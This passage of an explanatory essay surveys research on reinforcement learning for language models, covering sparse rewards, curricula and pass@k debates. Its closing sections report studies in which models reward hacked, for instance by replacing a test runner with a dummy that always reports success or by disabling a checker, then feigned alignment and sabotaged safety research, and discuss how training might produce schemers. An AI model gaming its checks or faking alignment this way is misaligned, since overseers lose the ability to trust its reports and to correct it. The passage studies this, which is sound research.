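Another way to supply early successes is to reward incomplete solutions. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with DELTA, a collection of programming puzzles. One group of puzzles comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for these puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program must accept a tape if it contains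 a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. In one failed attempt, its program rejected the tape at the first colour that didn't fit, when it should have gone back and looked for the sequence further along. The program also left out the commands that read the tape.

Sun and colleagues compared three rewards:

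| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | no progress |
| Share of test tapes handled correctly | levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of test tapes first, then pass or fail | under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps, then nearly 100% |

Partial credit can reward a model that has not learned to find the sequence, because a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is correct. Most of the differences in reward within a group are then between failed programs. After the switch to pass or fail, those programs all earn zero, and only the rare correct program earns credit. Partial credit still had to come first, because it made correct programs common enough for the pass-or-fail reward to work.

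### What happened in the flat phase

The model must have succeeded at least once during those 450 steps. Sun and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the original model, so a group of attempts with no successes left the model unchanged. If every group had failed, the model would have ended the phase as it began.

Each step used 768 attempts, 16 on each of 48 puzzles. A success rate of 0.1% would look like zero on a graph but would produce about 350 correct programs over 450 steps. Sun and colleagues also tried storing correct programs and adding up to three of them to the group whenever the same puzzle came up again. The jump then came earlier, which confirms that there were successes to store, though the model took longer to reach its final level afterwards.

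Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period in which a network seems to learn nothing. They describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But steady learning can also produce a long stall followed by a jump, without a sudden discovery. In the single-choice problem with a rare best action, the probability p of that action grew at a rate proportional to p², so 1/p fell at a steady rate. GRPO doesn't follow this rule exactly, but suppose the success rate p here did, and rose from 0.1% to 1% in 450 steps. Then 1/p would have fallen from 1,000 to 100, or by 2 per step, and the success rate would reach 50% after only another 49 steps.

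The flat phase was therefore a plateau, and a researcher who stopped the run at step 400 could easily have reported that the method failed. Longer runs take a lot of compute, however, since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end processors.

Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model and in programs that simulate bouncing balls. They present the results as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things its base model could not. Other researchers dispute this. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a large improvement over the base model may take exponentially many reward checks.

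The recipe doesn't always work. On a harder family of tasks, where the program has to put colours at the front of the tape, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed all its tests.

Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the model could reuse what it learned from them, as with the star graphs. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. In one family, the program had to identify tapes that match a pattern, and the model went on to master the original task. In the other, the program had to read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold, and the model's later progress stalled at a low level.

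### How learning passes from one difficulty to the next

A mathematical theory helps explain why a mixture of difficulties works. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that has to carry out a chain of L instructions, each of which turns one of d possible states into another. The model can already compute the result of every instruction but has to learn which one to apply at each step. It earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise.

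Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Under certain conditions, Huang and colleagues show that

average reward ≈ 1/d + (1 − 1/d) × Δ^L

learning signal is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The 1/d is the chance of reaching the right final state by luck. The table gives Δ^L for three chain lengths, with the same Δ for each. In the theory, Δ is lower for longer chains, so the differences are even larger than the table shows.

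| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 74% | 40% |

A model that starts at 0.5 can learn from chains of 5 steps but not from chains of 45. If it trains only on long chains, the gradient is exponentially small in L. Even the exact gradient is this small, so the model is on an extremely flat plateau in addition to rarely succeeding. Practice on short chains raises Δ, which makes longer chains learnable. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the model progresses from easy to hard problems without anyone ordering them.

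Whether it progresses smoothly depends on the difficulty ratio, which is the length of one level divided by the length of the level below:

R = L_(k+1) / L_k

The signal from short chains fades as the model masters them, because of the factor 1 − Δ. If the chains at the next level are only a few times longer, their signal becomes useful before the signal from the short chains fades. If they are much longer, the model has to get even better at the short chains while the signal from those chains weakens. The reward on the longer chains then stays near zero for a long time and rises quickly once it becomes visible.

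Huang and colleagues measure the wait from 99% reward on one level to 1% on the next. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

- for a large R, the wait is about (L_max/η) × d^(C − 1)
- for a moderate R, it is at most about (L_max/η) × d^(C − 1 − C²/(C + R))

L_max is the longest chain, η is the step size and C is a constant that reflects how well the model has learned the single instructions. "Large" means that R grows without limit as d grows, and "moderate" means that R stays between 2 and some fixed number. With C = 5, R = 3 and d = 100, the second wait would be nearly two million times shorter. The formulas describe what happens as d becomes very large, so they can't predict the length of a real training run.

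In these experiments, models learned harder problems when the gaps in difficulty were small enough. When a small network trained on chains of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on each length carried over to the next. When it trained on only 5 and 35 steps, it scored near zero on the longer chains throughout. Language models trained to multiply showed the same pattern. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that practised only on five-digit numbers scored zero for all 1,000 updates. With every length from three to nine digits in the mixture, scores rose on one length after another, but with larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, scores on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

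The ratio is hard to apply to real tasks, though. A ratio of 2, from three digits to six, was apparently too large for multiplication, while a ratio of 3 worked for the chains. This may be partly because long multiplication of N-digit numbers takes about N² single-digit products, so doubling the digits quadruples the work. Real problems also differ in more than length, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

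In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) separately prove a similar result for a simplified model that has to follow a chain to its end. If a fixed share of the examples start near the end, the necessary training time grows polynomially with the length of the chain, but if none do, the model hardly changes for an exponentially long time. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on systems of equations with 15 levels of difficulty. It solved 52.9% of the hardest systems after training only on those, 96.2% after training on a mixture of all levels, and 91.6% after training only on levels 1 to 10. Training only on very simple examples did not prepare it for the hardest ones.

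### When easy problems get in the way

Adding easy problems helped much less in ordinary mathematics. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter model failed in all 128 attempts. They mixed 256 of these with 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time. With this mix, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first than when it trained on them alone, but its performance levelled off at a lower point.

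Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference between the easy and the hard problems. The result probably differs from the star graphs because two mathematics problems can have little in common. In a smaller test with only two problems, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. Qu and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit, but entropy grew out of control and the model solved almost no additional hard problems.

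Giving the model the beginning of a human-written solution did help. For each problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening from which the model could succeed at least once. They trained it on an equal mixture of problems with and without these openings, and it learned to solve more of the hard problems without them. Go-Explore's training phase used the same idea, starting the agent partway along a known route.

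Training rewards only what the model writes itself, so the model doesn't learn to copy the opening. Qu and colleagues suggest that it revisits the given steps while reasoning and so learns to succeed from positions closer to the start. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

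A model may even be able to start solving such tasks without any reward. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that failed all 64 attempts at each of two software repair tasks. After 40 updates on its own reviews of its failures, it solved them 1.75% and 3.29% of the time. This evidence is weak, because a model that already succeeded 1.75% of the time would fail 64 attempts in a row about one time in three.

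### Bridged, not jumped

A model that always fails a pass-or-fail task earns zero reward, and no policy can earn less, so the region around the model is flat. It has no lower-reward region to cross, although people may describe its later success that way. The successful methods used smaller graphs, partial credit or the first lines of a solution to give the model smaller successes that led most of the way, so it didn't have to jump across the flat region.

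The same kind of bridge could in principle carry a policy through a real low-reward region. The agent with ten choices, for example, learns to do nothing if it starts from p = 0.5. If half of its episodes instead have only two choices, with the same penalty of 0.1 for each "right" and the same prize of 10, the average return on these short episodes is 10p² − 0.2p. Its slope at p = 0.5 is +9.8, while the slope on the long episodes is −0.8, so the average slope is positive, and it stays positive all the way to p = 1.

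During training, the return on the long task alone first falls from −0.49 to −0.54 and then rises to 9. Training on the long task alone would have pushed the policy back out of this dip, but the policy gets through because the combined reward never falls. An agent that starts below p = 0.06 still learns to do nothing, because any upward slope on the short task is too weak to outweigh the downward slope on the long one.

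The language-model results fit the claim when it is limited to a given training budget, since plain pass-or-fail training made no progress on the hardest tasks within the budgets researchers gave it. But developers may help a model without intending to, because they usually train on large collections of problems that vary in difficulty. The easier problems may lead the model to a behaviour it could not have found from the hardest problems alone.

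## How rare a success can be and still be learned

GRPO has nothing to reinforce when a model fails every attempt, but one success in a thousand attempts may be enough for the model to start learning. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how often a model must succeed, using small language models after setting each model's chance of making the right move. Their results also help with the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve.

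### The locked chest

In these puzzles, an agent has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools, such as a key or a hammer. The key is the usual tool and works 80% of the time. But on 5% of chests the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the agent can't tell a changed lock from bad luck.

It can still work out the odds. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

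0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The chance that the hammer will work is 21% after the key has failed once, 57% after two failures and 87% after three. If the agent has one try left after two failures, the key has only about a 34% chance of working (0.43 × 0.8), so the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

The researchers trained models with 10.7 million parameters from scratch on 9 million games played by a program. In some games the program switched tools at sensible times, and in the rest it waited for a fourth failure, which is too late to matter. The researchers changed the mix of games to vary how often the program switched after two failures, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. The models learned to switch about as often as the program did.

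The researchers then trained the models with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, with a reward of 1 for getting past the obstacle in time. The puzzles had nine obstacles, each with a usual tool, and they ran 30 models at each of seven levels of rarity. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the obstacles, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. The successful runs seem to have learned a general rule about switching after failures. One of them never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

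At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 runs learned to make the switch on most obstacles. None of the 90 runs did at the three rarest levels, where the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions in the games. Training in these runs cut the base model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. Because 19 in 20 chests still have their old lock, training kept rewarding the key, and raising the key's probability lowered the hammer's.

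### Counting groups that contain a success

A group of attempts can teach the model to use the hammer only if at least one attempt does so and wins. From the base model's probabilities, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many such groups each run should contain. Across 400 runs, about 10 expected groups gave a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine in ten. Their fitted curve is approximately

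chance of learning = 1 − e^(−0.0032 × D^1.5)

where D is the expected number of groups with a success. If each group were an independent lottery ticket, doubling D from 35 would raise the chance from about 50% to 75%. The curve gives about 85%, which suggests that successes build on one another.

The number of winning attempts is a worse guide. When the researchers used the usual 102,400 attempts on only 400 problems, in groups of 256, one run in ten learned to switch, compared with nine in ten when they used the same number of attempts in groups of 4 or 16. About 20 of the 400 chests would have had a changed lock, so a run with groups of 256 could expect at most about 20 useful groups, however many winning attempts each contained. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times, all ten runs learned.

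Repetition also helped when the number of groups stayed the same. Six of ten runs learned to switch when they saw each problem once, and all ten did when they saw each problem 32 times. Nine of ten uninterrupted runs succeeded, but only three of ten did when the researchers split the same budget into eight restarts from the base model. Resets rescued some agents whose networks had stopped learning, but here they erased a run's progress towards its first successes.

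At the 1-in-232 level, where all 30 runs had failed, the count also predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would succeed with four to eight times the budget, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that a 50% chance of success would require about 40 times the original budget, or roughly four million attempts.

The failed runs were not badly trapped either. When the researchers trained such runs for another 1,400 steps, 21 of 30 learned to switch, compared with nine of ten runs that started from the base model, a difference that could be due to chance.

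### One success in 10,000 attempts

Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and trains on groups of 16 attempts. About 0.16% of groups (1 − 0.9999^16) would contain at least one success, so getting 35 such groups would take about 22,000 groups in total, or 350,000 attempts. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 16 needed | Attempts needed | Attempts needed in groups of 256 |
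|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 236 | 3,800 | 9,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 2,200 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 22,000 | 350,000 | 354,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 2.2 million | 35 million | 35 million |

When successes are rare, the number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to the success rate, just as the escape time was on the single-choice plateau. Group size hardly affects this number, because a group almost never contains two successes. At the DELTA experiments' rate of 48 groups per step, 22,000 groups would take about 460 steps, which a university laboratory could easily run. A success rate of one in a million would require about 46,000 steps.

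These figures are only a guide, because the threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed their recipe in twelve ways and repeated seven of their tests each time. With a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. A strong penalty for drifting from the base model raised the number by about half, as did dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, but using both left it about the same as using neither. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted the results better than the number of problems or attempts, but the researchers could not predict the threshold for settings outside the range they had tested.

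Their largest model had 85 million parameters, and all the puzzles required the same skill. They also tried OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but could not train it on whole games because it made too many invalid moves to play them reliably. Large models may need far more successes or far fewer.

### Does training only make a model more reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current reinforcement learning doesn't give a model fundamentally new reasoning abilities. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the percentage of competition problems solved for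 one of their GRPO runs.

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, another of their trained models solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of them. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. The programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

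Entropy collapse explains part of the loss. Making the trained model's answers as random as the base model's helped it solve slightly more problems when given many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

Verma ran a smaller version of the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model and 30 mathematics problems. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result. But a difference of one problem could easily be chance. The training had also raised single-attempt accuracy by only 2.1 points, and a run that changed so little is weak evidence about what a longer one would do. Verma acknowledges that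 prolonged training with a different recipe remains untested.

### ProRL and its retest

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that such prolonged training can uncover strategies that base models don't find "even under extensive sampling". But training for longer is not enough by itself. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that when researchers continued a run with unchanged settings, its score on programming problems suddenly dropped. In other cases, progress levelled off while the policy moved sharply away from the reference model.

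The remedy was to replace the reference model with a recent version of the policy and restart the optimizer. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the penalty for distance from a fixed reference eventually outweighs the reward.

A formula in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen. For a pass-or-fail reward and a penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success by e^(1/w). With w = 0.2 the factor is about 148, so a problem that the reference solves once in 10,000 attempts levels off at a success rate of 1.5%. If the developers then make this policy the new reference, the ceiling rises to 69%, and a second reset raises it to 99.7%. The resets raise the ceiling that the penalty imposes without giving the model any information about the task. With w = 0.04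 the first ceiling would be practically 100%, so only a strong penalty can cause a plateau in this way.

Wu and colleagues retested the ProRL models with far more attempts per problem, mostly between 1,024 and 8,192. For the second version of the model, they counted 2,388 questions that both it and its base model solved, 48 that only the trained model solved and 175 that only the base model solved. Even if the two models were identical, each would solve some questions that the other missed by chance, but the two counts should be roughly equal. The imbalance therefore suggests that training made some correct solutions too rare to find in practice.

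They also tested the first version on puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym, with very different results from one puzzle to the next:

| Puzzle | One attempt, base | One attempt, ProRL | Most attempts tried | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a graph of 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
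| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

At 1,024 attempts on the dice puzzle, the base model solved 48% of the problems and ProRL solved 100%. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that training had doubled the number of solvable problems. On the graph puzzle, the base model was still improving when the test ended. Boxnet is better evidence of a real gain, because the gap between the two models was wider at 16,384 attempts than at one.

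Part of the gain that ProRL first reported on these puzzles may have come from formatting. The trained model had learned the required answer format through training on Reasoning Gym, while the base model often wrote correct answers in a format that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before making their comparison.

### Where training did reach new problems

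Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, achieved much larger gains by helping models with problems at the edge of their ability. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem, chose ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten slightly too hard for it, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to these. They then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

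Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this curriculum raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum models succeeded in 226 of the 538 cases where a base model had failed a test problem, and failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded. In the ProRL retest, losses outnumbered gains.

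These gains depended on the teacher's solutions as well as reward, because the solutions showed the models what to reinforce. The test conditions may also have contributed. One of the five, a recent DeepSeek model, solved only 15% of MATH500 problems in a single attempt before training, whereas an older DeepSeek model of similar size scored 94% in Wu and colleagues' tests. Something in the setup, such as a limit on answer length, probably lowered the models' scores, so some of the new successes may have come from the models adapting better to those conditions.

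In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give stronger evidence for what reward alone can do. They trained a small model from scratch on a made-up rewriting language, so they knew everything it had seen. Suppose one rule lets the model replace ae with c, and another lets it replace bc with a. It can then reduce bae to bc and bc to a, writing out each step. The task is to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The full solution fits at the first level of difficulty, and each level after that adds one step.

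At levels 4 and 5, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO training on levels 1 to 3 alone, with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to shorten its work, for instance by going straight from bae to a.

Because the researchers could check every step, they could see that training first made the model better at single steps. Compressed steps started to spread after about 5,000 updates, and by about update 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. The model reused many of the same shortcuts on later problems, so it wasn't depending on a new lucky guess each time.

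Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, and most of the shortcuts it produced were invalid. The difference lies in how the two methods treat failed attempts. GRPO reinforces a step roughly in proportion to

(share of successful attempts that contain it) − (share of failed attempts that contain it)

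If an invalid shortcut appears in two of four successes and three of four failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. A model trained to imitate only the successes learns the shortcut along with everything else in them.

When the base model's training data contained few long runs of reductions, compressed steps never became common during reinforcement learning. Adding more reductions didn't help if they were scattered among other steps.

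The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logical circuits. At four levels where the full solution was too long, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one shortcut on seven of nine circuits where it applied, although training had never required it. It never used a structurally different shortcut on the 11 circuits where that would have helped.

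In both tasks, the starting model failed mainly because it reached its token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of the same problems step by step. Training taught it a shorter procedure, which is a real gain but a narrower one than learning to solve problems whose steps it didn't know.

### What repeated sampling can show

The two sides often use "can solve" for different numbers of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no test can show that its chance of producing a correct solution is zero. If n independent attempts all fail, the most one can say with 95% confidence is that the success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

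| Failed attempts | The success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

At a success rate of 4.6%, about half of all groups of 16 would contain a success, so GRPO might have had plenty to learn from on Verma's ten unsolved problems. Even at the locked-chest rate of 0.037%, it would take only about 6,000 groups of 16 to have even odds of a success.

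Training can also find successes that testing each problem separately would miss, because it lets the model combine what it learns from many problems. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 similar problems once in 10,000 attempts on average, and all of them depend on the same skill. If researchers test it with 1,024 attempts at each problem, about 90% of the problems will appear unsolvable. But if GRPO trains it with only 352 attempts at each, in 22 groups of 16, about 35 groups across all the problems will contain a success. If the model then learned to apply the skill to every problem at once, as in the chest puzzles, it would seem to have gained an ability the base model lacked.

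Whether that ability is new depends partly on whether one counts single steps or whole procedures. As on the star graphs, gains on single steps multiply. Raising the accuracy of each of ten steps from 40% to 80% raises the success rate of the whole procedure from one in 9,500 attempts to one in nine. Yue and colleagues could say that the base model could already do every step, while Abdulsalam and colleagues could say that it almost never completed the procedure. Wu and colleagues suggest that combining steps in this way may be one source of ProRL's gains on puzzles such as Boxnet.

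The base model can score higher at large k for more than one reason. A trained model that concentrates on one approach will lose problems where that approach fails, but the base model's extra successes may include correct guesses. Even a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers can inflate the score over thousands of attempts. Most of these comparisons used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they can't establish how much prolonged training adds to the largest models.

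Pass@k also can't show whether training will reinforce a behaviour once the model tries it. The locked-chest count works because switching raises the reward immediately. If the model has to cross a low-reward region first, its early successes can still earn less than its usual behaviour, and collecting more of them will push it further away from the new behaviour.

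## What the record implies about whether training can produce schemers

A schemer is a model that does well in training largely to gain power later. If training can't cross low-reward regions, one way a model might become a schemer looks much less likely. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a probability of about 25% that standard training on long and varied real-world tasks would produce a schemer, assuming the model is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

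### Two ways to become a schemer

Training rewards a model only for what happens within an episode, but a schemer cares about what happens afterwards. Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire such a long-term goal.

In the more common story, the goal arises for other reasons and only later leads to scheming. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. It develops the goal of collecting them over all time, because in training that goal works just as well as collecting them within the episode. Later the model learns that it is being trained and that training can change its goals. It then does whatever earns the most reward, so that its goal survives and the model can pursue it freely after training.

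Carlsmith thinks the first step is one of the weaker parts of this story, because training gives a model no direct reason to care about anything beyond the episode. Developers could also offer the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it not to wait. They would have to do this before the model understood its situation, because afterwards it might take the coins now as part of its strategy.

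In the second story, training produces the long-term goal because a schemer earns more reward. Suppose a model understands its situation, but its goal is to satisfy its curiosity within each episode, which lowers its reward. Training could correct this by making the intended task its goal. But it could also extend the curiosity goal to all time, since a model with that goal would have a reason to earn full reward for now. So many long-term goals would give it the same reason that one of them may be very close to its current goal. Carlsmith compares this to having ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles, in which case the nearest is probably Chinese. But earlier training has pointed the model roughly towards the intended goal, so a small correction might be enough.

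### The small-steps objection

Carlsmith doubts the second story mainly because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, responds only to the effects of tiny changes. It can't compare the current model with a finished schemer and move to whichever gets more reward. The story therefore seems to need a path of tiny changes from the current model to the schemer, each of which raises the reward.

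Such a path may not exist. If training makes the model's curiosity reach slightly further into the future, the model may still have no reason to scheme, because it can't escape modification within that time. Carlsmith also asks us to imagine a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the connections in his brain seems likely to make him devoted to the distant future. A model might likewise need both a new goal and new machinery for reasoning about training.

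Carlsmith calls this a "relatively strong objection" to the second story, but he doesn't rely on it, because people have poor intuitions about which paths exist in a space with as many parameters as a large network has. People also once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve in small steps. He also describes a mixed case in which a model already has many drives, and one of them happens to produce some scheming. Training could then gradually give that drive more influence, with each increase raising the reward a little.

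The objection is stricter than the claim about low-reward regions because it requires every step to increase reward, so a stretch of flat reward would also block Carlsmith's path. This is right for exact gradients, but when gradients are estimated from samples, a policy can drift across a flat stretch or, with enough luck, get through a dip in reward.

### Can training reinforce what a model never tries?

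People who argue that "reward is not the optimization target" also object to inferring that training will produce a policy just because that policy would earn the most reward. As in any sampling failure, an update can't directly favour a behaviour the agent has never tried. One example from this debate is a StarCraft agent that could earn a million points by exploiting a glitch with 300 exact actions. Even with only two options at each step, random play would find the glitch about once in 10^90 attempts.

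A 2025 essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, applies part of this argument to language models. It suggests that many current models finish training without exploiting certain flaws in their rewards simply because they never tried to. A model might also attempt a crude exploit early in training, lose reward for it a few times and never try a subtler version that would have earned reward.

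The argument is weaker for a model that can plan, because it may be able to work out that an untried action would earn more reward without discovering it by accident. But planning could also prevent exploration. For example, an agent that has learned to want raspberries could earn much more reward by fetching a blueberry. If it foresees that training would then make it want blueberries, it might avoid them to protect its current goal. Critics reply that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the larger reward and would go and get it, but this holds only if the agent wants reward rather than raspberries.

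### When models learned to cheat

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured, as OpenAI's boat did by circling in the lagoon. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude models had learned to reward hack on coding tasks from its production training, and that this had also affected their other behaviour.

Anthropic had told the models about the hacks in advance. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes Anthropic's two methods. Anthropic either described the hacks in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that explained them. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov), Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks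 without such help.

After learning to hack, the models pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when a model learns something narrow and then behaves badly in many other ways.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from GPT-OSS. All four learned to hack in most runs when the prompt described the hacks, even if it also told the models not to use them. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, all four learned. The tasks rewarded the same hacks in each case, so the reward alone didn't determine whether a model found them.

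Hacking did not spread consistently to other behaviour. Among the runs that hacked after training on documents, average misalignment rates across the tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. In one test, a model framed a human colleague in 65% of its attempts, but another model became less misaligned after training with both the documents and the prompt.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, without telling them about any hacks. Both found some fairly easily, with help from a curriculum that encouraged exploration. GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS-120b is the larger of the two GPT-OSS models that had failed to learn to hack from documents alone, so whether a model finds a hack depends heavily on the tasks and their order. Hacking spread to some new coding environments but produced almost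 no broader misalignment.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test of what a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to cheat. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but could cheat by editing the target or the program that checks the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then had the other models imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Most of the larger models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and trained that model again with the same reward, it almost never cheated.

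If a model copied the examples exactly and cheated 1.2% of the time, about 18% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a cheat. That would be more than enough by the locked-chest count, although the models' initial rate was close to zero. The cheating examples therefore seem to have removed a sampling failure. They may also have influenced how the models cheated. The model that reached 96% cheated almost entirely by disabling the check, while one that had learned from reward alone changed the target to a number it could reach.

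These results are good evidence that reward can turn a rare behaviour into a habit, but they don't show a model crossing a low-reward region. A hack earns reward the first time it works, so the model's reward doesn't have to fall first. The results also don't show that reward selects for scheming. Khalifa and colleagues state that their work doesn't address scheming, which requires deliberate deception in pursuit of a goal.

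The Anthropic case comes closer, because some of its models did pretend to be aligned. But the coding tasks rewarded passing tests, and the pretence was a side effect. In that respect the case resembles Carlsmith's first story, in which an unwanted trait arises for reasons other than the reward it brings.

### Does a half-formed schemer earn less?

Most agents in the earlier cases got stuck because the better behaviour was too rare or because early attempts at it lost reward. Nobody has measured whether a model that had only partly learned to scheme would have either problem. A simple example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on.

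Suppose a model earns an average reward of 0.80 because its goal is slightly wrong. To become a schemer, it needs to have a long-term goal and to reason that doing well in training would serve that goal.

| | Does not reason about training | Reasons about training |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term goal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long-term goal | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A long-term goal alone costs 0.05 because, as Carlsmith points out, the model wastes effort on consequences that training doesn't reward. Now suppose the model reasons about its training in a share q of episodes. Giving it the long-term goal changes its average reward by

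0.25q − 0.05

If q is below 20%, the half-formed schemer gets less reward than the original model, and training removes the long-term goal. If q is above 20%, acquiring the goal increases reward from the start, so there is no low-reward region to cross. The two agents choosing between a and b had a similar problem, because switching increased their reward only if both switched. But a model that already reasons about its training has made half of the change before it acquires the long-term goal.

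Language models could well start above such a threshold. Carlsmith notes that a smart model may be close to understanding its situation once it has learned to predict text, because it has already absorbed much of the relevant knowledge. Before hacking a test, GPT-OSS-120b often wrote something like "let's cheat", so it was reasoning about how to get reward. That uses some of the same knowledge as reasoning about how to protect a goal from training, though the two are different.

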